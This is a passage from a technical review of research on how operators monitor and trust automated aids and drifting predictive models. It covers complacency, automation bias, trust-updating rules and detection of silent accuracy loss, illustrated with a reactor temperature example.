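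The experiments fit this account fairly well. In the 1992 report, people tracked better when software took over the gauges or the fuel, which suggests that they moved their attention to the work they still had. Because the computer corrected any gauge fault a participant missed, the participant could miss one fault after another and still believe the software was doing well. In a plant, a bias update can similarly close the gap between the predicted and measured values before anyone has looked at it.

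However, Parasuraman and colleagues measured key presses, so a missing key press could mean that someone didn't look at the gauge, or that they looked and didn't notice it was wrong.

False alarms can make operators check a system more often rather than less. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 39 maritime students supervised automated ship systems. The students checked the systems more often when some of the alarms were false, though they also took longer to solve problems. A model that degrades without triggering any alarms doesn't prompt operators to check it.

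People also differ in how well they monitor automation. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a companion review on complacency, describes a study by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students again did a combination of gauge, fuel and tracking tasks. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about trusting and relying on automation were worse at monitoring the automated task. But they were also worse at tracking, which they did by hand, and questionnaire scores correlated strongly (0.71) with a measure of everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs. The questionnaire may therefore partly measure how attentive people are in general.

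### Two hours at a radar screen

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, expected to find the same decline but did not. Working for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, they had 40 students each watch 16 simulated aircraft for two hours. The students looked for pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path, and half of them had a computer aid that pointed out such pairs. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs, one in the first half-hour and one near the end.

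The aid gave no sign when it missed a conflict, but the correct altitudes were on the screen throughout. Each conflict began suddenly and lasted up to 90 seconds. Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed (two per student), while students without it caught 36 of the same 40.

The aid slowed students down at first. Those who had it took 28.2 seconds on average to notice the first missed conflict, compared with 14.1 seconds for students without it. By the end of the session the means were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant. The researchers had predicted the opposite, that reliance on the aid would grow.

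Thackray and Touchstone suggest that the students tried hard because the instructions had stressed their role as a backup. The students also had no joystick task or fuel tanks to distract them, so their situation was closer to the single-task condition in the 1993 article, in which people also did well.

Time limits also affect what counts as a miss. A student who took 28 seconds to notice a conflict scored a hit, but the same delay in the gauge experiment would have been a miss because the limit there was ten seconds. Some of the misses in that experiment might therefore have been hits with a longer limit. A drifting prediction stays wrong for days or weeks, so an operator who checks less often should usually just take longer to notice it.

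The radar experiment also measured noticing separately from comparing. Sometimes three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, and students noticed them as quickly at the end of the session as at the start. But without the aid, the average time to find two matching altitudes rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 seconds in the second. The researchers inferred from the steady response to the Xs that the students were still scanning the screen. They thought fatigue mainly affects the detection of events that a person has to work out.

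If the screen shows only the predicted and measured temperatures, an operator has to compare the two numbers to notice a gap. A tired operator might quickly notice that one number had vanished but take much longer to notice that 353 and 350 no longer agree.

Thackray and Touchstone warn against reading too much into their result. Two hours is short, and real systems fail far less often. They thought only long field studies or highly realistic simulations could settle the matter.

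### Watching and doing

An operator who supervises a model mostly watches, and experiments disagree on whether people notice faults sooner when they watch a system or when they control it. In an experiment by Young, people who watched an automatic controller took two to five times as long to detect a fault as people who controlled the system themselves. But pilots in Ephrath's landing simulator were better at detecting faults on the axis the autopilot was flying. Wickens and Kessel (1977) set out to explain this conflict in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection*.

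Workload is one possible reason operators stop comparing the two values. *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings* (Ephrath and Curry, 1977) reports that pilots' workload was lowest when they monitored an automatic approach and highest when they flew it themselves. To reconcile conflicting findings on whether being in control helps people detect failures, Rouse later proposed that it helps if it provides useful cues and leaves enough spare attention to use them. Gawron finds this plausible.

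Wickens and Kessel tested the effect of workload directly. Their five participants either controlled a moving symbol on a screen or watched an autopilot do it, and reported sudden changes in how the system responded to control. Controllers noticed the changes sooner than watchers and were only slightly less accurate. Adding a second tracking task made detection worse for both, but making that task harder had no further effect. Extra work alone therefore did not reproduce Ephrath's result.

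The kind of fault probably matters as well. Wickens and Kessel changed how the system responded, so controllers had to change their movements, which gave them a second source of information. Ephrath's faults pushed the aircraft off its path, which a pilot can see on the instruments without touching the controls. This fits Rouse's point about cues.

Operators who cannot feel a model's error through the controls may still benefit from taking part in other ways. In a second experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier, 30 maritime students diagnosed faults with one of two systems that gave the same advice. One required students to enter values from the ship's subsystems, and the other was fully automatic. Students took more incorrect actions with the automatic system. The experiment did not involve a drifting model, but it suggests that handling the measured values can help people even if the computer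 still produces the advice.

### How often should an operator check?

Complacency here means checking a system less often than its chance of failure warrants, but this definition doesn't specify how often is enough. Moray and Inagaki's objection to the experiments centred on this gap. If a system rarely fails, the best strategy may be to check it rarely, and someone who follows that strategy will sometimes miss a failure. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. Researchers would have to show that the person checked less often than a correct standard requires.

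*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes such a standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and looks for the one with the lowest penalty. This best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people using automation with constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time. According to the paper, this is inconsistent with complacency as the cause of their poor performance.

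Software that catches only 9 of 16 faults plainly needs watching, yet in the 1992 report, people who used such software throughout did not monitor it significantly better than people with the more reliable version. Rational neglect is a weak explanation for the first group's behavior, unless they took the instruction to concentrate on the other tasks more seriously than the researchers intended.

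A simplified calculation for the reactor shows how a standard can work. Let *c* be the cost of one comparison, *k* the cost of each day with an undetected fault, *F* the average number of days between faults and *T* the number of days between checks. If one look is enough to reveal a fault, the fault goes unnoticed for *T*/2 days on average, and

cost per day = *c*/*T* + *kT*/(2*F*).

Comparing the two values every *T* = √(2*cF*/*k*) days minimizes the combined loss from checking and from wrong predictions. Suppose a comparison takes one minute (*c*), each day with a wrong prediction is as bad as losing 30 minutes' work (*k*), and the model goes wrong once in 240 days (*F*). The best interval is then four days, so an operator who checks twice a week is checking often enough by this standard.

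But one look is not enough for a slow drift in noisy readings. Gai's square law, stretched from seconds to days, gives a delay of about √(140*T*) days for the reactor's drift of 0.1 °C a day. If that replaces *T*/2 in the formula, the operator should check more often:

| Average time between faults | Best interval if one look is enough | Best interval for the slow drift | Delay in noticing the drift |
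|---|---|---|---|
| 24 days | 1.3 days | 6 hours | 6 days |
| 240 days | 4 days | 1.2 days | 13 days |
| 2,400 days | 13 days | 5.7 days | 28 days |

The calculation uses invented costs and assigns the same cost to small and large errors. It also assumes that the operator remembers every earlier comparison, which is unlikely when comparisons are almost six days apart. But it shows that an operator can compare the values often enough to catch sudden faults but too rarely to catch slow ones, and that the delay is longer for more reliable models even when the operator follows the best possible schedule. In the last row, the prediction is off by 2.8 °C before the operator notices.

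### After months of accurate predictions

When a reactor model has been right for six months, most of the conditions that reduced checking in the experiments are present. The model has been consistently reliable, the operator has other work, and nothing on the screen changes when the model starts to drift. The experiments may underestimate the problem, since their participants knew to expect failures and usually encountered several within an hour.

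The reactor's operator has more chances to notice the model's error, because it remains and grows, whereas the gauge faults disappeared after ten seconds. This helps only if the operator still compares the two values when glancing at them, and if no bias update has brought them back together.

Finding the first drift may not bring operators back to their old level of checking either. In the 1992 report, the software stopped working completely, and participants who had grown used to constant reliability still did not catch up with the others over the next 20 minutes and 32 unflagged faults. An operator whose model is drifting has much weaker evidence that anything has changed.

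## When the model and the measurement disagree, which do operators believe?

People often follow a wrong automated message even when correct instruments on the same screen contradict it. In most experiments, the rate was between a fifth and three quarters. Few of these people seem to have compared the two and decided that the computer was right. In the experiment that examined this most closely, ten of the eleven people who went wrong either hadn't checked all the relevant values or had looked at them without taking them in.

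The errors in these experiments were all sudden, and most of the aids gave a message or a diagnosis instead of a number. None of the experiments showed a prediction drifting slowly away from a measurement.

### Correct gauges and a fallible aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who had only their instruments. The task resembled those in the gauge experiments on complacency, but this aid could give wrong instructions as well as miss faults. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

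Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed marked points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. For half of them, an on-screen panel also announced these events and which button to press. The researchers warned this group that the panel could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

In six of the 100 events, the panel announced nothing. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). In another six, the panel gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students obeyed 3.92 of these instructions on average (65%). Nearly a quarter of the students obeyed all six, and only one obeyed none.

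The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, because they did better on the events it announced correctly.

These students underestimated the aid, judging its instructions to be right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Their low trust did not stop them from following it when it was wrong. A better predictor was whether they felt the aid had relieved them of watching the gauges and map. Students who agreed that it had tended to follow more of the wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

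The students could see a valid reading throughout, as operators can in the reactor. But the panel gave the students instructions to press a button, whereas a predicted temperature doesn't come with an instruction. The students also had a joystick task that needed constant attention.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone and found no significant difference in their errors. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. The second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a colleague in a control room has other work.

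Professional pilots make the same errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation failed to report a problem or reported one wrongly. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues, and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable makes pilots check. When explaining their decisions, some pilots also "remembered" cues that had not been there.

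### Not looking, not taking it in, or not believing it

An operator can follow a wrong prediction despite a correct measurement in three ways. They may not look at the measured value, may look at it without taking it in, or may notice the contradiction and decide that the prediction is right. Only the last, which psychologists call discounting, involves a belief about which source is correct. The flight experiment could not distinguish between the three because it recorded only button presses.

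Skitka tested for discounting with written scenarios in which 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions, each of which stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On average they had no preference for either source, and they usually went with the more reliable one.

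In two further scenarios, one about a car and one about a nuclear plant, one source indicated that action was needed while the other indicated that all was well. Students tended to follow the source that indicated a need for action. In the nuclear scenario, they followed the computer in 68% of choices when it recommended a shutdown, and the gauges in 69% when the gauges indicated that a shutdown was needed. If this carries over to the reactor, an operator might act on predicted or measured overheating with little regard to whether the prediction or the measurement is more reliable.

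Skitka concluded that the students in the flight task had mostly failed to check the gauges. The scenarios are evidence against a general preference for computers. But in them, people were told about the contradiction and how reliable the sources were, and an operator whose model has drifted gets neither piece of information. The scenarios also could not be used to test whether people look at a gauge without taking in its reading.

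Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a setting closer to a real control room. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. An alarm signalled each fault, and for 42 of the students an aid also identified the cause. The other 14 had to find the cause themselves.

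Students could check the aid's diagnosis against the system's tank levels, flow readings and history graphs. Each was hidden until the student clicked on it, then stayed visible for ten seconds. Two to four values were enough to confirm or rule out most diagnoses. The students had spent a long session learning how to make these checks, and the researchers had explicitly warned them to do so.

After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted it, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Mouse clicks showed that 7 of the 18 had skipped at least one necessary check and the other 11 had opened every value they needed.

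These values plainly contradicted the diagnosis. Students who rejected the diagnosis had spent longer on each value than they did when the aid was right. Those who accepted it had spent no longer than usual. This suggests that they checked the values without noticing anything wrong, although the timing alone could not prove it.

The second experiment tested it directly. Another 88 students used the same simulation, and the aid again gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which values the student had looked at and what they showed. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis:

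- Six had not checked all the necessary values.
- Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they showed. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the reading they had opened was much lower.
- One had seen and understood the contradiction but followed the aid anyway, and could not give a clear reason.

Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall what they had seen, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the errors of the four who reported wrong values. They seem to have filled in what they expected to see, as Mosier's pilots did. Eleven people are too few for reliable proportions, but this is the experiment that separates the three explanations, and discounting was the rarest.

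The share of participants who follow a wrong diagnosis varies widely, even in the same simulation. Manzey and colleagues report rates of 21% in an earlier study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey and 75% in another by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey. Most of the participants who erred had not checked the diagnosis properly.

It is also unclear whether an aid that only gives information is safer than one that also recommends an action. In the first experiment of 2012, one version of the aid named the cause, another also listed the necessary actions, and a third carried them out once the student agreed. The differences were small, with the wrong diagnosis misleading 6, 7 and 5 of the 14 students in each group, respectively. However, Manzey and colleagues also describe a study of icing by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in which pilots followed wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted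 it. In that study, a wrong aid did more harm when it recommended a response as well as describing the ice. A display that shows only a predicted temperature is closer to the versions that only gave information.

When the predicted and measured values are shown side by side, operators don't have to click to compare them, so they will probably look at both more often. This helps less when an operator sees 353 and 350 and notices only that both are about right.

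### Prescriptions, X-rays and eardrums

In medicine, the evidence against a wrong computer suggestion is often harder to read than a gauge. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe drugs for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of requested drugs contained one that was dangerous for them. The software gave correct alerts for some patients and none for others. For the rest, it gave no alert for the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one instead.

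| Alerts | Missed the dangerous drug | Left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

In the right-hand column, the figure for wrong alerts refers to the drug with the false warning. In the condition with no alerts, students were told that the software was not checking for errors. They missed far more of the dangerous drugs when it appeared to be checking but gave no warning. This is the more worrying result for a model that degrades without an alarm, because operators may also take the lack of a warning to mean that all is well.

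The students had no measured value to compare with the alerts. They could open a drug reference from the same screen, and the researchers had told them to trust it over the alerts. To use it, they had to read about a drug and apply what they read to the patient, which takes much more work than comparing two temperatures. This may explain why so many students erred without a second task to distract them, whereas people in the complacency experiments did well when they had only gauges to monitor. Yet neither interruptions nor longer drug lists made a significant difference.

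Radiologists see the image themselves but have to interpret it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. An AI system appeared to suggest a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks, for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to build the radiologists' confidence in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

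Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the computer's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, this fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones. These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. Sánchez points out that real systems are wrong much less often than the one in the study, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow on an image has more reason to defer to a computer than someone looking at a thermometer that reads 350 °C.

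An AI system that flags nothing can also mislead radiologists. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 Swedish primary-care physicians and medical students to diagnose 21 eardrum images, first without advice and then again with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had invented the probabilities, making them point to the right diagnosis for 18 images and to a wrong one for three.

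The advice raised overall accuracy from 64% to 75%. On the three images with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%. Physicians with at least 11 years' experience did better on these images, but their accuracy also fell, from 56% to 36%. Counting every answer shows how often people changed their minds:

| First answer | AI suggestion | Cases | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 322 | Wrong in 174 (54%) |
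| Wrong | Right | 1,530 | Right in 784 (51%) |
| Right | Right | 3,132 | Wrong in 284 (9%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 455 | Right in 44 (10%) |

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched from right to wrong answers about as readily as from wrong to right. They seem to have been poor at telling good advice from bad, but the AI made only three wrong suggestions, so the result depends heavily on which images the researchers chose. The last two rows show that some answers changed in a direction the advice didn't support, so some of the switching probably came from uncertainty about difficult images.

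Language models can mislead physicians in the same way. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult a language model's unaltered suggestions for six written cases. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much the course helped. In another experiment in the review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

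### Rejecting a model that is right

Operators can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct model. Parasuraman and Riley call the neglect of useful automation *disuse*. Disuse is an obvious risk after a model has failed, because operators have learned that the model can be wrong but may not know when it is.

One failure is enough to damage trust. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, half the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. Among those who then worked with it for two hours, trust ratings dropped sharply and recovered only after about 20 correct diagnoses. These students also became more careful, checking 97% of the values needed to confirm the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for students who had not seen it fail. They remained more careful even after their trust had recovered.

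That is a good response to a failure, and it was possible because a few clicks were enough to check whether the aid was right. Hedman and colleagues' participants could check the advice only against the image. They kept a wrong diagnosis in 746 of the 1,530 cases in which the AI suggested the right one. The researchers had not told them about any failures, so many were probably just sticking to their first answer.

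People may also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half could use GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians might have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or written poor prompts, but did not test either explanation.

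In the prescribing experiment, students overrode correct alerts in 8% of cases. The patients came in random order, so some students had already seen false alerts before they overrode a correct one, but the results don't show whether this was why they did so.

The right amount of distrust is harder to define for the reactor's operator. In the gauge and prescribing experiments, the researchers told participants which source to rely on. The operator has no such guarantee, and if the reactor itself has changed, the two sources can disagree without either being faulty.

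A simple calculation shows what the operator could reasonably believe. Suppose a steady gap of +3 °C has appeared, the three possible causes rarely occur together, and each would produce the same gap. The probability of each cause is then its yearly chance divided by the sum of all three chances. The yearly chances in the table are invented. In the last column, the operator has seen the model drift once before and now thinks drift is twice as likely.

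| Cause of the gap | Chance in a year | Probability, given the gap | Probability after an earlier model drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model drift | 20% | 63% | 77% |
| Process change | 10% | 31% | 19% |
| Sensor drift | 2% | 6% | 4% |

With these numbers, the thermometer is right 94% of the time, so the operator should nearly always believe the measurement. But in a third of the cases where the thermometer is right, the reactor has cooled and the model hasn't drifted.

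If a model has drifted before, it is more reasonable to blame it for a new gap between prediction and measurement. But even after doubling the chance of model drift, the operator should expect almost one gap in five to come from a real change in the reactor. An operator who habitually blames the model would miss all of these changes.

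## Do people lower their reliance as a model's accuracy falls?

People usually lower their estimate of a model's accuracy when it makes more errors, but they do so slowly, and only if they find out which outputs were wrong. Whether they then rely on it less depends partly on how good they think the alternative is.

Most experiments on this question use answers that are either right or wrong. If we count a reactor prediction as right when it is within 2 °C of the thermometer reading, the model is right about 95% of the time before the drift. On the thirteenth day, when the drift has reached 1.3 °C, it is right about 76% of the time.

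### Learning from each error

The *delta rule* is a simple account of how people learn how reliable something is:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The rule has the same form as the correction in Gai's model of the observer, with a learning rate *α* in place of the gain.

Suppose an operator believes that a model is right 95% of the time and updates that estimate with a learning rate of 5%. After one wrong prediction, the surprise is −0.95 and the estimate drops to about 90%. If the next prediction is right, the estimate rises by only about half a percentage point.

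Suppose the accuracy suddenly falls from 95% to 75%. At first the operator's estimate is 20 points too high, and each checked case removes, on average, 5% of the remaining error. After *n* checked cases the estimate is 20 × 0.95ⁿ points too high, so it takes about 27 checked cases for the error to fall to 5 points. If the operator checks only one case in ten, that takes about 270 cases in total. In a plant that gets one laboratory result a day, 27 checked cases take almost four weeks, no matter how often the model updates its prediction on the screen.

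A higher learning rate shortens the delay but makes the estimate fluctuate more. While the accuracy stays at *p*, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(*α* *p*(1 − *p*)/(2 − *α*)).

| Learning rate | Checked cases needed to come within 5 points | Total cases if one in ten is checked | Standard deviation of the estimate at a steady 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 1,380 | 1.5 points |
| 5% | 27 | 270 | 3.5 points |
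| 20% | 6 | 60 | 7.3 points |

With a learning rate of 20%, a single error lowers the operator's estimate of the model's accuracy from 95% to 76%, so the operator would often suspect a model that has not drifted.

If a model's accuracy falls gradually, an operator's estimate of it lags behind. On the thirteenth day of the reactor's drift, the model's true accuracy is 76%. An operator with a learning rate of 5% would on average estimate it at 78% if they compared predictions with measurements hourly, 87% if they did so every eight hours, and 91% if they did so daily.

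### People who see every answer

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises earlier research showing that people's trust in an automated system rises after it succeeds and falls after it fails. The delta rule predicts changes in the same direction. It is harder to establish how far and how fast trust changes, because researchers have to ask people about their trust again after every case.

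In *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability* (2021), Hutchinson, Farrell and colleagues had students classify ships with advice from an automated aid. After each ship, the students saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the aid's next answer would be right. In one experiment, some students had an aid whose accuracy switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. In another, the aid's accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and then returned to 90%. All the changes were sudden and came without warning.

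The students' estimates did not match the aid's true accuracy at the start. After the aid had performed poorly for a while, they rated it lower than they otherwise would have, even though it was working well again. In a companion experiment, the aid was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other, then 75% for both. Each group's estimates moved towards 75% but did not reach it within 80 ships. Estimates were lower immediately after the aid gave a wrong answer.

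It is hard to reproduce both this sharp reaction to the latest answer and the slow overall adjustment with a single learning rate. Across the three experiments, which had 240 usable participants, a version of the delta rule with two rates fitted the estimates best overall. In this version, a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and uses the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold. A sudden drop in accuracy pulls the fast estimate away from the slow one. In a very slow drift, the two would fall almost together, so the person might never switch to the fast one. None of these experiments included a slow drift, however.

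The students also varied widely. Among those whose answers clearly favoured one rule, the share best fitted by a rule with no learning ranged from 7% to 47% across the groups. It was particularly high in the group whose aid's accuracy fell only from 90% to 70%. Some of these students may not have been trying. But they had only one task and saw the correct answer every time, which is more help than most operators get.

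People who lower their estimate of a model's accuracy don't always rely on it less. Hutchinson and colleagues found that students were more likely to accept the aid's advice if they rated its reliability above their own. This is sensible, because someone who is right 70% of the time without help should still follow a model that has fallen to 75%, at least if they can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Someone who is right 85% of the time should stop following it, and with a learning rate of 5% would need about 14 checked cases to reach that point. The reactor's operator can read a thermometer instead, so as long as the thermometer is sound, even a small loss of accuracy is a reason to ignore the predicted temperature.

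After a period of low reliability, the students' acceptance of advice matched their stated estimates of the aid's accuracy less closely. In the companion experiment, students whose aid had started at 60% accepted its advice at rates closer to its true accuracy than their estimates were. Operators' estimates of a model's accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it.

People's reliance on a model may generally respond too weakly to its accuracy. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. The aid's reliability differed from person to person, and those with the most reliable aid fell furthest short of the best possible use of it, because they relied on it too little. The aid did not get worse during the task, so the study doesn't show what happens when a good model declines. But people who never relied fully on a model have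 less reliance to give up when its accuracy falls.

### A silent loss of five or ten points

It is hard to find experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which an AI aid gets worse gradually. The closest is an analysis by Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of 12 scenarios, they first saw at least 60 cases to learn how reliable the aid was. They then checked the aid's output on 100 more cases and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought its overall reliability had declined.

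The aid's accuracy started at 75% or 90% and then fell by 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without any signal. The loss was a fixed difference from the accuracy in training and apparently not gradual. The table gives the chance that a typical participant had reported a failure, calculated from the statistical model that Tan and colleagues fitted to the reports.

| Loss of reliability | Start at 75%, after 40 cases | Start at 90%, after 40 cases | Start at 75%, after 100 cases | Start at 90%, after 100 cases |
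|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 21% | 13% | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 49% | 53% | 91% | 94% |

After 40 cases, accuracy had to fall by about 10 points before half the reports were made. After 100 cases, it had to fall by 2.5 points if the aid had started at 75% accuracy, and by 4.6 points if it had started at 90%. Tan and colleagues suggest that people are more inclined to dismiss early errors as chance when the aid starts out reliable.

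That fits the data, but participants were not necessarily worse at judging the better aid, since they made far fewer false reports about it and were about as likely to report a 10-point loss in either aid. The threshold for the 75% aid was lower partly because participants were generally more willing to report that it had failed, even when it hadn't.

The task was also hard in itself. If errors occur at random, an aid that is right 90% of the time makes about 10 errors in 100 cases, give or take three, and one whose accuracy has fallen to 85% makes about 15. Those counts vary enough to overlap, so even a perfect observer would sometimes misjudge whether accuracy had fallen after seeing 100 cases.

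Participants varied widely in how readily they reported a drop in accuracy. When the aid's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, someone one standard deviation readier than average to report had an 89% chance of reporting the drop within 100 cases, compared with 16% for someone one standard deviation less ready than average. Two operators on different shifts could therefore see the same errors and disagree about whether accuracy had fallen.

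All the participants knew to watch for a decline in accuracy and had just learned what normal looked like, so a busy operator would probably need a larger decline or more time to notice it.

### Reacting too little and too much

A few extra errors may mean that the model has changed, or they may be due to chance. To judge which, the operator needs to know how often such models change and how much more common errors become when they do. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) showed, with a simpler problem, that people give both facts too little weight.

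Forty participants watched a computer draw coloured balls. It began with a bin of mostly red balls, and before each draw it might switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. After each draw, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened. They knew the contents of both bins and the chance of a switch before each draw, which ranged from 2% to 20%. The main colour made up 90% of the balls in each bin in the clearest condition and 60% in the noisiest.

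The right response to a blue ball varies enormously between these conditions. Suppose the first ball is blue. If a switch has a 20% chance and the bins are clear, the probability that it has happened is

(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%.

If a switch has a 2% chance and the bins are noisy, the same formula with 0.02, 0.6, 0.98 and 0.4 gives 3%.

Participants' reactions varied with the conditions, but not enough. With frequent switches and clear bins, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimate by 23 points but raised it by only 12. With rare switches and noisy bins, it should have raised the estimate by 6 points but raised it by only 2. Massey and Wu call this *system neglect*, meaning that people respond mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it. They predict how conditions will compare, with under-reaction greatest when changes are frequent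 and signals clear, and over-reaction most likely when changes are rare and signals noisy. In this first study, participants under-reacted in 11 of the 12 conditions, and the under-reaction was greatest where the theory predicts.

Practice helps only a little. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) repeated the task with 240 students. Each student stayed in one condition for 20 sequences of ten draws and found out after each sequence whether and when the switch had happened. This time, students in the stable, noisy conditions over-reacted on average. The overall pattern weakened with experience but was still present in the last four sequences, and most of the improvement came in the conditions with clear signals.

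Li and colleagues show how one habit can produce both over-reaction and under-reaction. Suppose a person raises the estimate by a fixed amount for every blue ball. To come closest to the correct probabilities, that amount should be 5 points in the most stable and noisiest condition and 58 points in the least stable and clearest one. Someone who always uses 25 points over-reacts in the first condition and under-reacts in the second.

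A model that seldom drifts resembles the stable conditions. The clarity of the signals depends on the model's accuracy. If accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, errors become five times as common, so each error is fairly strong evidence of the drop. If it falls from 75% to 65%, errors become only 1.4 times as common. System neglect would therefore make operators most likely to raise false alarms about a mediocre model that rarely changes. The 31% false reports about the 75% aid in the inspection task are consistent with this. Operators would be most likely to under-react when an accurate model drifts often, for example in a plant where the raw material changes frequently.

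The comparison is loose because the switches between bins were sudden and participants knew all the relevant probabilities, whereas an operator usually has to guess how often a model drifts.

### When few outcomes are known

In all these experiments, people learned the correct answer or could check it. Many operators can rarely do either, for instance because a patient's outcome arrives months after the prediction. Under the delta rule, an unchecked case doesn't change the operator's estimate of the model's accuracy. An operator who stops comparing the two temperatures because the model has always been right will therefore keep believing indefinitely that it is 95% accurate.

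If operators look up the laboratory result only when a prediction seems odd, their estimate of the model's accuracy covers only the odd-looking predictions. A drifting model can make many errors that look ordinary, and the estimate leaves these out.

Without any outcomes, people can still notice how often the model agrees with their own judgement. This is a weak substitute. Take a yes-or-no question that the person answers correctly with probability *h* and the model with probability *a*. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

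*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*).

When a model's accuracy falls, its agreement with a person who is right a fraction *h* of the time falls by only 2*h* − 1 times as much. If the person is right 80% of the time, a drop in the model's accuracy from 95% to 75% lowers agreement from 77% to 65%. If the person is right 60% of the time, the same drop lowers agreement from 59% to 55%, which would be very hard to notice from day to day. Agreement may not fall at all if the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both learned from the same past cases.

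## When can a model be wrong and still agree with the measurement?

A wrong prediction can agree with the measured value if the measurement is an input to the model, if a routine correction keeps reducing the gap between them, or if both values depend on the same failed instrument. In each case the gap stays small, so even an operator who compares the two values every hour may miss the fault.

### A prediction that includes the measurement

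Suppose engineers improve the reactor's model by letting it use the outlet thermometer as well as the other instruments. The new prediction is a weighted average:

prediction = *w* × measured value + (1 − *w*) × estimate from the other instruments

Suppose *w* is 0.8 and the reactor is at 350 °C. The other instruments correctly give 350 °C, but the thermometer reads 340 °C. The prediction is then 0.8 × 340 + 0.2 × 350 = 342 °C. The screen shows a gap of 2 °C between the prediction and the thermometer reading, although the thermometer is wrong by 10 °C and the prediction by 8 °C.

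The gap contains only a fraction 1 − *w* of the sensor's error. The gap's ordinary noise shrinks by the same fraction, so someone who knows how small the gap usually is can still find the fault. An operator who reacts only to gaps above a fixed limit, such as 2 °C, will probably miss it.

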